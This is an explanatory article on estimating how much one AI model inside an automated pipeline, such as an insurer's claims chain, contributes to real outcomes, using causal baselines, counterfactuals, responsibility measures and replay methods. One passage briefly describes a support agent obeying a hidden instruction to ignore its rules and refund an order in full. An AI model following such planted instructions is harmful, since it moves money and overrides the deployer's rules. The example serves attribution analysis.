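# Attributing real-world consequences to one AI model inside an automated pipeline

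## How a model sits inside an automated pipeline

Organisations use AI models to help decide routine cases such as insurance claims, refund requests and job applications. In many of these uses, the model never interacts with the person concerned. It receives material prepared by other software, and its answer goes to more software or to an employee who may follow, change or ignore it. Attributing a consequence to the model means estimating how different the outcome for people, money or property would have been if something else had been used instead.

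Suppose an insurer refuses a claim it should have paid. A document reader extracted the date and amount from an uploaded invoice, and a language model read those fields and recommended refusal. A set of rules checked the recommendation against the policy's limits, a clerk reviewed the refusal and left it unchanged, and a letter generator wrote to the policyholder. A fault in any of these five components could have led to the same letter. The company that trained the language model may know precisely how often it errs on a test set without knowing how many policyholders were refused payment because of its errors.

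### Fixed chains and agents

A pipeline is a chain of steps, automated or human, that turns an input into a decision or action. A component is any replaceable part of the pipeline, such as a model, a rule set, a tool or a reviewer. An embedded model is an AI model whose output goes to another component rather than directly to the person affected. The model developer trains and supplies the model, and the deployer runs the pipeline and acts on the results.

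Engineers also use the term "compound system" for a product built from several model calls, tools and rules. The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces the term to a post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, and a second survey, *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), notes that people often use it interchangeably with "language model pipelines" and "multi-agent systems". Much of a compound system can be ordinary software that sits between the model calls, and *Compass* (2026) lists data retrieval, input routing and aggregation as examples. A pipeline, as defined above, is broader than the product because it also includes the clerk and the letter.

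*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model trained on a company's historical warranty claims and confined to one intermediate task. The model reads a customer's complaint and its cause, then proposes a corrective action to the human claim adjuster. In about 80% of the cases evaluated, the proposal nearly matched the action on record. This figure measures agreement with past practice, so it does not show what adjusters would do with the other fifth of the proposals or whether customers would be worse off.

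The difficulty of attribution depends a lot on whether code or the model chooses the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, where prewritten code sets the path, from agents, where the model directs its own process and tool use. In a workflow, an analyst can list the steps before any case arrives and count the cases at each handoff. An agent may take four steps on one case and forty on the next, and a different choice at the second step can mean the third never happens.

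*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and refund the order in full. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but it follows mechanically from the decision one step earlier. The insurer's letter generator likewise carries out refusals that it did not decide.

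Insurers already run chains of this kind. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes one in which character-recognition software extracts information from uploaded invoices, AI models validate fields such as the policy number, and people handle uncertain cases. Fully automated processing handled 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025. For claims over food spoiled by power cuts in Australia, Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* lists seven AI agents (planner, cyber, coverage, weather, fraud, payout and audit), after which a person makes the payment decision. Allianz calls this system agentic, but the order of checks looks largely fixed, which would make it closer to what Anthropic calls a workflow.

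### The claims pipeline in numbers

The insurer above and its figures are invented, and the figures stay the same throughout. The document reader extracts fields, the language model recommends payment or refusal, the rules apply limits, a clerk reviews refusals, and the insurer sends a letter. The count includes only claims that the insurer ought to pay.

| Each month | Claims |
|---|---|
| Claims that ought to be paid | 10,000 |
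| Model wrongly recommends refusal | 300 |
| Of those 300, wrong because the reader passed on a wrong field | 45 |
| Clerks overturn the recommendation (60% of 300) | 180 |
| Wrong refusals sent to policyholders | 120 |

The model's output is a recommendation, and the outcome is what finally happens to the policyholder. The model makes 300 errors in 10,000 recommendations, or 3%, and 120 valid claims, or 1.2%, end in refusal. The pass-through rate is the share of a component's errors that reach the outcome uncorrected, which here is 120 out of 300, or 40%.

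The model recommended refusal on the 45 claims with a wrong field, but would have recommended payment if the field had been right. A developer who tests the model on clean fields will therefore see only the other 255 errors. The table also doesn't show how many of the 120 letters resulted from the reader's errors. If clerks catch both kinds of error equally often, the number is 18, but a clerk who checks the invoice might spot a misread date far more easily than a misjudged policy clause.

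### Drawing the pipeline as a graph

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, model the making of AI products as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point (a node) is a component, and an arrow runs from one component to another that depends on it. A component's parents feed it directly. Its ancestors are all the components from which some path of arrows leads to it. One of their examples is a chain in which a character-recognition tool feeds a text extractor, which feeds a model that scores job candidates, which feeds a hiring tool. They restrict their analysis to models and datasets, but nothing prevents an analyst from adding rules and people as nodes:

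```
documents ──► reader ──► model ──► rules ──────────────► letter
    │                                │                     ▲
    │                                ▼ (refusals only)     │
    └────────────────────────────► clerk ──────────────────┘
```

The clerk receives input from both the rules and the original documents. Access to the documents makes correction possible, because a clerk who saw only the extracted fields could not tell that the reader had misread one.

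Hopkins and colleagues use the graph to identify several difficulties, most of which also apply to the insurer. The owner of a component usually knows its parents, sometimes its grandparents, and seldom anything further up, so the evidence available in practice depends on which party can see which step. Control is also dispersed. A model developer can release an update that changes the refusal rate while the insurer changes nothing, and the insurer may be unable to undo it. The graph can also contain loops. If last year's decisions become training data for next year's model, that model is trained on wrong refusals as if they were correct.

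Their warning about blending matters most for the method. When one organisation fine-tunes another's model (trains it further on its own data), the contributions mix, and nobody can easily tell which contributor supplied which behaviour. Attribution is therefore easier at the handoffs between components than inside a model with several makers. Asking each supplier for an explanation and combining the answers does not help much either. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, for a common kind of local explanation, the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

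The nodes can also be organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to build a network of about 9,700 actors, from chip makers to the users of finished products. Either kind of graph shows where influence could travel, but describing the size of that influence requires causal terms.

### The causal terms

An intervention is a deliberate change to one component or step while the rest is left to respond. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for it is *do*. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) sets out Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question, which for the insurer look like this:

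- Association, $P(\text{refused} \mid \text{model recommends refusal})$: among valid claims on which the model happened to recommend refusal, how many policyholders received a refusal? The answer is 40%.
- Intervention, $P(\text{refused} \mid do(\text{model recommends refusal}))$: if someone forced that recommendation on valid claims chosen at random, how many would end in refusal?
- Counterfactual: this policyholder received a refusal after the model recommended one. What would have happened to the same claim if the model had recommended payment?

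The first two probabilities can differ because of confounding, where something else affects both the model's behaviour and the outcome. In the diagram, the documents affect both. A smudged invoice makes the reader and the model more likely to go wrong, and it also gives the clerk less information. The 300 claims are therefore probably harder than average. If the model were forced to recommend refusal on 300 valid claims drawn at random, clerks would likely overturn more than 60% of those recommendations, since most of the claims would be plainly sound. *Outcome-Aware Agents* explains that the two probabilities are equal when the analyst takes the full state into account and nothing unobserved affects both action and outcome. An insurer that never recorded scan quality cannot meet that condition.

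A structural causal model makes this precise. It describes a system as variables, each computed from its causes plus chance. For the insurer two of the equations would be

$$M = f(F, U_M), \qquad C = g(R, D, U_C),$$

where the model's recommendation $M$ depends on the extracted fields $F$, and the clerk's decision $C$ depends on what the rules pass on, $R$, and on the documents $D$. The two $U$ terms stand for chance, such as the randomness in a language model's sampling or how tired the clerk is. The intervention $do(M = \text{pay})$ deletes the first equation, puts the constant "pay" in its place, and leaves the clerk's equation alone.

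Averaged over many cases, the effect of a component on an outcome is then a difference between two interventions. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, calls this difference the average causal effect. For the insurer, let $Y$ be 1 if the policyholder receives a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let $a$ and $b$ be the two recommendations under comparison, such as "refuse" and "pay". The effect is

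$$P(Y = 1 \mid do(M = a)) - P(Y = 1 \mid do(M = b)).$$

The calculation for a single case has three steps. The analyst infers the chance terms from the record, changes the one variable, and recomputes the outcome with the same chance terms. For the refused policyholder, the analyst keeps the invoice, the misread date, the clerk and the afternoon the same, and changes only the recommendation.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) stresses that the average effect and the single-case effect are distinct quantities and can differ widely. Compared with a recommender that never refuses a valid claim, and assuming the rules would let those payments through, the insurer's model adds 1.2 percentage points to the refusal rate on average. It changes the outcome from payment to refusal for 120 policyholders and changes nothing for the other 9,880. Nobody can check the effect in a single case directly,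 because the alternative never happened.

A model's counterfactual effect is the difference between the outcome with the model and the outcome under a stated baseline, which is whatever would have been used in the model's place. The 120 was calculated with the faultless recommender as the baseline, and using old rules or another model instead would each give a different figure.

### Why an error rate is not an effect

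A simple way to estimate how component errors affect outcomes is to multiply the stages' accuracy rates. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a ten-stage pipeline for reviewing medical research, calculates that if every stage is 95% accurate and errors are independent, about 60% of cases pass through all ten stages without an error. It adds that this calculation substantially overstates the problem, because people correct some errors along the way and many of the rest do not compound.

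How much later stages correct varies widely. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, passed multiple-choice questions through a planner, an executor and a critic, each of them a language model, and recorded when a later stage repaired a wrong answer or made a right one wrong. Repair rates ran from 1.3% to 10.0% depending on the model and its role, and harm rates from 0.25% to 1.9%. With the same model in all three roles, a structured handoff raised accuracy on 127 programming questions from 61% to 98% but made practically no difference on a set of logic questions. A model's error rate in isolation would not have predicted these results.

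Because later steps correct some of a model's errors, improving the model can also reduce harm by less than the drop in errors suggests. Suppose the insurer's supplier halves the wrong recommendations from 300 to 150 a month. If the 150 that disappear are all easy cases that clerks were already overturning, policyholders still receive 120 wrong refusals a month, and the pass-through rate rises from 40% to 80%.

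Other errors do no harm even though nobody catches them. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) tested a two-stage system for finding items on data dashboards, in which the first stage picks out the relevant chart and the second looks for the target inside it. Of 38 first-stage errors, 24 reached the final output, a pass-through rate of 63.2%. In some of the other 14 cases, the second stage had little to correct, because the first stage's box failed the scoring rule but still contained the target. In another 15 cases, both stages were correct by their own measures but the system failed, which can happen when a box that passes the scoring rule cuts off the target. A pass-through rate therefore depends on what the evaluator counts as an error.

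*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, reports similar evidence from its own construction pipeline. Entries with a fault in an earlier step accounted for only 15.73% of the final errors on one path and 3.17% on another, by word count. These shares indicate that most errors arose in the later steps, but they need some care because only a minority of entries had an earlier fault.

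How far an error spreads depends on how the pipeline's components are connected. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a retrieval error in a straight chain may contaminate everything after it, while a coordinating model that checks its workers against independent evidence can keep the same error local. If the coordinator instead sends one false premise to every worker, the error spreads through the whole system. The insurer would face this problem if it copied each refusal into a fraud register that other departments consult. A policyholder could then lose several claims because of one misread date.

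*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested the same models alone and in four kinds of team, with matched computing budgets. Compared with a single agent, the best team arrangement scored 80.8% higher on financial analysis, and the worst scored 70% lower on a planning task set in Minecraft. Because the models were the same in every arrangement, a score for a model alone could not explain these differences.

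Finally, other organisations' models may make the same mistake. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten language models choose between pairs of generated job applicants. They compared each model's raw version with its post-trained version, which had further training to follow instructions and make better judgements. Post-training improved the models' selection on skills and experience. It also made their decisions more alike, and the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The applications were simulated, so these figures do not describe an actual labour market. An applicant in that 17.3% would still be rejected if an employer swapped its model for any of the other nine. Measured against that baseline, each model has no counterfactual effect on the applicant, although the ten together exclude the applicant.

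## What "the model's effect" is compared with

The figure of 120 wrong refusals a month comes from comparing the language model with a faultless recommender, which was never an option for the insurer. Suppose the rules the model replaced would have led to 90 wrong refusals on the same 10,000 valid claims, and clerks working alone would have made 60.

| What would have handled the claims instead | Wrong refusals a month | Effect of the model |
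|---|---|---|
| A recommender that never refuses a valid claim | 0 | +120 |
| The old rules, with clerks reviewing refusals | 90 | +30 |
| Clerks alone | 60 | +60 |

Each figure in the last column is correct for its row. A supplier that reports +30 and a critic who reports +120 may be using the same records, so a claim about the model's effect means little without a stated baseline.

### Choosing a baseline

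The most useful baseline is usually the alternative that a decision-maker is considering. An insurer thinking of switching the model off should compare it with whatever would immediately replace it, probably the old rules. A developer about to release an update should compare it with the previous version, and that comparison can favour the update even if clerks alone would do better than either version. A buyer choosing between suppliers should compare the model with the rival supplier's.

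"No automation" is a less neutral comparison than it sounds, because the figure of 60 assumes that the insurer has enough clerks to read all 10,000 claims properly. If it does not, people with valid claims would wait longer for their money, and a count of wrong refusals would not include that delay.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm against a default action, which they choose to suit the question. The natural default is a placebo when assessing the harm a medicine does, and standard clinical practice when assessing the harm done by a negligent medical decision.

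People with different interests may disagree about the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a patient who dies after an automated system overlooks an operable brain tumour. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than humans overall, so using it is the best policy, and the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy. An insurer could give the same reply to a policyholder whose claim a clerk would have paid. The paper treats the default as an input to its definition of harm. This doesn't settle such disputes, but it makes clear that the two sides disagree about the default and not about what happened.

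### Whether replaceability should count

Suppose that without this model, the insurer would have bought a rival that also led to 120 wrong refusals a month. Compared with the rival, the model adds nothing to the total. It is harder to say whether this should count in its developer's favour.

The practical argument for counting it is that if the rival would do equally badly, withdrawing this model does not reduce the number of wrong refusals, and the effort would do more good elsewhere. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) notes that regulators, cloud providers and buyers all have reasons to ask whether other models could replace a given one. The paper's test sends the same inputs, altered in the same ways, to the model and its peers. It then finds the weighted mixture of peers that comes closest to the model's responses and measures what the mixture fails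 to reproduce. If the mixture reproduces everything, sending each query to a peer chosen at random, with those weights as probabilities, would give the same response on average.

You's paper also proves that ordinary logs, however large, cannot provide this measure when the models have handled different inputs. The insurer's logs have this problem because the rival model never processed the claims. The analyst cannot rely on Shapley values either. They are a common way of dividing credit among components, but a fully redundant model can still receive a positive one. Even if the two models matched perfectly on average, they could harm different people, since the rival might refuse a different 120.

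The argument against counting replaceability is that an action can harm people even if something else would have harmed them anyway. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that decides whether to bomb a camp. It is meant to protect refugees from rebels camped nearby who are about to kill them all, but it bombs the refugees' camp by mistake. The refugees would have died either way, but the intuition that the drone harmed them is strong, and Beckers and colleagues want a definition of harm that fits it.

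Replaceability can also excuse everyone at once. In the hiring simulation by Bone and colleagues, the developer of any one model could truthfully point to nine others that rejected the same applicants. Suppliers also benefit from claiming that a customer would have bought a similar product anyway, and outsiders can rarely check that claim.

Replaceability is therefore relevant when deciding whether to withdraw or repair a particular model, but it is a much weaker defence for harm already done. Where several suppliers' models make the same mistake, the analyst should also estimate what would happen without any of them.

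### From the average to a single claim

An effect of +30 is a net figure that very different patterns of harm and benefit can produce, so it does not mean that the model harmed 30 people. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive. The first harms nobody, but half of the people the second kills, or 10% of its patients, would have recovered without it. More generally, Richens and colleagues prove that the average effect equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so neither can be worked out from the average alone.

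A policyholder who receives a wrong refusal might ask whether the old rules would have paid. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study a quantity that answers this kind of question, the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without the supposed cause, given that both did happen. Let $x$ mean that the model handled the claim, $x'$ that the old rules did, $y$ that the policyholder received a refusal, and $y'$ that the insurer paid. Then

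$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y),$$

where $y'_{x'}$ means that the insurer would have paid if the old rules had handled the claim.

Suppose the insurer assigns valid claims at random to the model or the old rules and finds refusal rates of 1.2% and 0.9%. Tian and Pearl show that, under random assignment,

$$\frac{\max[0,\; P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min[P(y \mid x),\; P(y' \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)}.$$

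The lower bound is (120 − 90)/120, or 25%, and the upper bound is 100%. The range is so wide because the refusal rates are the same however many people both systems would refuse. If the same 10,000 claims pass through both systems and the 120 people the model refuses include all 90 refused under the old rules, the model made the difference for only 30. If the two groups don't overlap, it made the difference for all 120.

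The lower bound is the exact answer only if the model would also refuse everyone the old rules would have refused. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity and note that people who quote such percentages rarely state it. It would be a strong assumption here, because a language model and a set of rules are likely to make mistakes on different claims.

Additional measurements on each case can narrow the range, as *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows. Suppose 80 of the model's wrong refusals involve photographed invoices and 40 involve digital ones, while the old rules' 90 include 20 photographed and 70 digital. At most 20 photographed and 40 digital claims can appear in both groups, so the overlap is at most 60 and the lower bound rises from 25% to 50%.

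Records of what people chose for themselves can also help. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, which suggests that the drug was necessary for only about one in eight deaths among its users. Among 2,000 people who made their own choice, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The non-users account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without the drug. The probability of necessity is therefore 100%. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to illustrate the method, but an insurer whose staff once decided which system handled each claim could combine records of those decisions with a trial in the same way.

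*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that even ideal data on average effects usually leave a range of possible values for the probability of necessity in a single case. Replaying individual claims can narrow that range because it applies the old rules to each claim. Suppose the insurer replays the 120 refused claims and concludes that the old rules would also have refused 50 of them. The probability of necessity is then 70/120, or 58%. Compared with the old rules, the model newly harmed 70 people. It also spared 40, because the old rules would have refused 90 people, including only 50 of the 120. The difference between 70 and 40 is the average effect of +30.

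The figure of 50 assumes that a clerk who left the model's refusal unchanged would also have left the old rules' refusal of the same claim unchanged. Rerunning the old rules on a computer can't test this assumption, because it doesn't recreate the clerks' original review. If clerks trusted the old rules less and would have overturned 10 of those 50 refusals, the overlap would fall to 40 and the probability of necessity would rise to 67%.

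Clerks may also be inconsistent from one day to the next. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests methods for diagnosing failed agent runs, explains that a corrected rerun needs a placebo rerun for comparison because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. For the insurer, a placebo would mean showing some clerks the same claim and recommendation twice.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) sorts individual errors in a similar way. In its experiment, a weak image model read chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia and passed uncertain cases to a "doctor", simulated by a stronger image model. The combined system made 158 errors. The doctor working alone would have made 85 of these errors and avoided the other 73. Because the paper sorts only the combined system's errors, it leaves out any patients whom that system diagnosed correctly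 but the doctor alone would have misdiagnosed, the equivalent of the insurer's 40.

### Where the "but for" test fails

The probability of necessity is the chance that a case passes the "but for" test, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without the supposed cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes two kinds of case in which the test gives an odd result.

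In one, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The fire is overdetermined, meaning that it has two sufficient causes and removing only one changes nothing. Neither therefore counts as a cause under the test. In the other, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw pre-empts Billy's, and fails the test even though it plainly broke the bottle.

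Both patterns can occur in the claims pipeline. Suppose the model misreads a policy clause and recommends refusing a valid claim, and an outdated payment limit in the rules would also lead to refusal. Assume the clerk leaves any refusal unchanged. If the model and the limit check both run, the refusal is overdetermined. If the software skips the limit check whenever the model recommends refusal, the model's recommendation pre-empts the check. Changing the recommendation to "pay" would then trigger the check, and the policyholder would still receive a refusal.

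Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the probability of necessity is too crude for processes with several stages, where the steps between cause and effect also matter. Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that takes those steps into account, and Halpern's 2015 version simplifies it. Under this version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
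2. There is some set of other variables such that, if the analyst holds them at the values they actually had and changes the event, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of the event would satisfy the second condition.

The "but for" test is the special case in which the analyst holds nothing fixed. To apply the full definition to the insurer, let $M$ be 1 if the model recommends refusal, $L$ be 1 if the limit check refuses, and $R$ be 1 if the policyholder receives a refusal. In the pre-emption case the equations are

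$$L = 1 - M, \qquad R = \max(M, L),$$

and the actual values are $M = 1$, $L = 0$ and $R = 1$. The analyst holds $L$ at 0, because the check did not in fact refuse anything, and changes $M$ to 0. Now $R$ is 0, so the model's recommendation is an actual cause of the refusal. The outdated limit is not, since the check never ran.

In the overdetermined case, $L$ is 1 whatever the model recommends. If $L$ is held at 1, changing $M$ leaves $R$ at 1, and payment occurs only if both $L$ and $M$ are changed. Halpern's 2015 definition therefore treats the pair as the cause and each member as part of a cause. The two earlier versions let the analyst set $L$ to a value it did not have, so they count each member as a cause by itself. Halpern says there is no convincing way to prove that any such definition is the right one, and judges the versions by how well they handle examples.

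The choice of variables can also change which events count as causes. Halpern shows that if the forest-fire model records how the fire started (by match alone, by lightning alone or by both), the match and the lightning each become full causes. An insurer that records the grounds for each refusal could therefore reach a different answer from one that records only "refused", even if both use the same definition. Halpern's version also assumes fixed equations, but a language model's outputs can vary by chance. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites Beckers's 2025 extension to models without that assumption.

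### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions only sort events into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. They give a cause a degree of responsibility of

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Something that is not a cause scores 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people must change sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1. In the overdetermined refusal, $k$ is 1, so the model and the limit check each have a degree of 1/2. If a third check would also have refused the claim, all three would have a degree of 1/3.

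The degrees need not add up to 1, and in the 6–5 election they add up to 6. They measure how close the outcome was to depending on each cause, so treating them as shares is misleading. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them in engineering, where a system cannot tolerate the failure of a component that has a degree of 1 for a successful result.

In cases of pre-emption, the score depends on a judgement about which alternatives are reasonable. Suzy's throw scores 1 if the analyst may consider a situation in which Billy throws and misses. If that situation is ruled out because Billy's aim is perfect, the analyst has to suppose that Billy does not throw. This counts as one change and lowers Suzy's score to 1/2.

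Most of the insurer's wrong refusals are simpler. The model recommended refusal and a clerk left it unchanged. If either had acted differently, the policyholder would have been paid, so both pass the "but for" test and have a degree of 1. If one report attributed 120 refusals to the model and another attributed 120 to the clerks, both would be counting the same refusals, and adding their figures would count each one twice.

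Shared causes of this kind may be common in multi-agent systems. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) studied a pipeline of language models that solved school mathematics problems. Several solvers sent answers to an aggregator, which had a declared duty to combine them in a specified way. In 138 of 145 failures, the paper found that a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, because the aggregator would have prevented the wrong answer if it had done its duty. The proportion may not carry over to other pipelines, because Du and Chen planted some of the faults and the result depends on giving the aggregator that duty. But it shows how much a method can miss if it always attributes a failure to a single component.

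### Effects that pass through the clerk

The replay calculation assumed that clerks treat a refusal the same way whichever system recommended it. In practice, a new model may change how they work. Suppose the old rules wrongly recommended 200 refusals a month and clerks overturned 55% of them, which leaves the 90. The model wrongly recommends 300 and clerks overturn 60%, perhaps because its written reasons are easier to check. If each overturn rate would also apply to the other system's recommendations, there are four possible totals:

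| Wrong refusals a month | Clerks overturn 55%, as under the old rules | Clerks overturn 60%, as under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules recommend | 90 | 80 |
| Model recommends | 135 | 120 |

Adopting the model raises wrong refusals from 90 to 120, a total effect of +30. Part of this effect is mediated, meaning that it comes from the change in the clerks' behaviour. If the old rules had stayed but clerks had overturned 60%, wrong refusals would have fallen from 90 to 80, so the mediated effect is −10. The direct effect is that of replacing the old rules with the model when clerks already overturn 60%, which is 120 − 80, or +40. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) defines the two effects this way, so they add up to the total.

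Another common definition, given in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), measures the direct effect while clerks keep their old habits. Here that is 135 − 90, or +45. The two direct effects differ because a better overturn rate saves more people when there are more wrong recommendations. For a controlled direct effect, the analyst fixes the clerks' behaviour at a chosen level under both systems. With no review, this effect is 300 − 200, or +100, which is more than three times the total effect on policyholders. A developer who compares only the two systems' recommendations is measuring this no-review effect.

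Leaving out the mediated effect can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that suggests treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while a clinician decides whether to override it. After a bad outcome, an analyst might find that a different suggestion would have saved the patient. That could be because the clinician would have overridden it, not because it was a better treatment. The paper proposes a measure of how much of an action's effect passes through chosen people or agents over several rounds of decisions. In its simulations, which include sepsis treatment, a large part of an action's effect often came from how others responded to it.

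### Contribution, blame and liability

None of these quantities measures blame. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew before acting. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

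Blame may depend more on what someone ought to have known than on what they did know. A doctor who was unaware of a drug's well-documented side effects has no blame relative to what they actually knew, but may have a great deal relative to what a competent doctor would have known. The same distinction applies to a model developer who never learned that the insurer's reader misreads photographed invoices. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the agent's alternatives, though they consider both necessary for a moral judgement.

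An AI can be held responsible for an error even when it had no effect on the outcome. In the X-ray experiment, the AI had not flagged for review 83 of the 85 errors that the doctor would also have made. Flagging them would have changed nothing, but Qi and colleagues still assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging mechanism, because a responsible system should ask for help when it might be wrong. This reason is a standard of conduct, which can't be derived from a counterfactual comparison.

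Du and Chen report separately whether a party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach affected the outcome, and how much harm followed. A clerk who skips a required invoice check has breached a duty even if the check would have revealed nothing. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They offer their findings as evidence for courts, insurers and regulators to weigh, because dividing legal liability also involves doctrine and discretion that a causal analysis does not cover.

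## Replaying a run with one step changed

The most direct way to estimate what one step contributed to an outcome is to restore a recorded case to the moment before that step, change the step, and let everything after it happen again. The insurer did a simple version of this when it put 120 refused claims through the old rules. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank such replays as stronger causal evidence than scoring the intermediate steps or tracing which information later steps used. The method has five stages:

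1. Record what each step received and produced.
2. Rebuild the state just before the step in question.
3. Change one thing and leave the earlier steps alone.
4. Run the rest of the pipeline forward many times.
5. Compare the outcomes with those of reruns in which nothing changed.

Suppose the insurer takes one of the 45 claims where the reader passed on a wrong field, in this case a misread date, and runs the model 20 times with the misread date and 20 times with the correct one. If the model recommends refusal 19 times with the misread date and never with the correct one, the misreading raises the chance that it recommends refusing this claim from about 0 to about 95%. A single rerun would be much weaker evidence, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

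### What to record

A log of messages is rarely enough to replay a run. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not replay other researchers' published failed runs because the logs held only the agents' messages to each other. They collected new runs and saved more at every step: the conversation with all tool outputs, each agent's role, prompt and tools, and the model's name and sampling settings. Adding this to one existing agent framework took an engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code. The insurer would need to save more than this, because that system solved mathematics problems and had no outside world to record.

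| What to record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Original documents and extracted fields | To separate the reader's errors from the model's |
| The exact text sent to the model, including instructions and tool descriptions | To put the model in the same position again |
| Versions and settings of the reader, model and rules | The insurer may have updated them since |
| Replies from other systems, such as the policy database | The records may have changed since |
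| Random seeds and the position in the random sequence | To make chance events repeat |
| What the clerk saw and decided | To know where a person affected the result |

A saved state needs to include the run's position in its random-number sequence, which is easy to overlook. Software usually takes its "random" numbers from a fixed sequence that starts at a chosen seed. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 mid-run states in a simulated environment where tool calls sometimes fail at random. They restored each state and followed a fixed script, with no language model involved. Even with the same seed, the restored run departed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states had left out the original run's position in the sequence, and including it removed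 every difference.

The five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing the copies alone would not have revealed the fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who publishes a replay result to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run. The mismatches never changed the final grade in their experiment, where the script retried failed calls, but an agent might do something other than retry.

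Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to reproduce 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Using the declared settings, they matched the printed output, database changes and test results of 42 runs. When they reset the random numbers before every interaction, they matched 68. Most of the 26 extra mismatches under the declared settings were only differences in the printed details of login tokens. When they compared only database changes and test results, the gap between the two methods shrank to 4 runs.

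Two reconstructions can pass all of these checks and still behave differently later. In one case, after the same log-out command, a program could add a playlist in one reconstruction but not in the other. The first had used many different login tokens, while the second had used only one, which the log-out cancelled.

### Why hosted models do not repeat themselves

A language model's temperature setting controls how random its choice of each next word is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable word, so the same input should give the same answer, but on hosted services it often doesn't.

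Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why a model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can slightly alter the model's calculations and change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely.

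According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the chips also affect responses. The effect is worse in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because a seed controls only the sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

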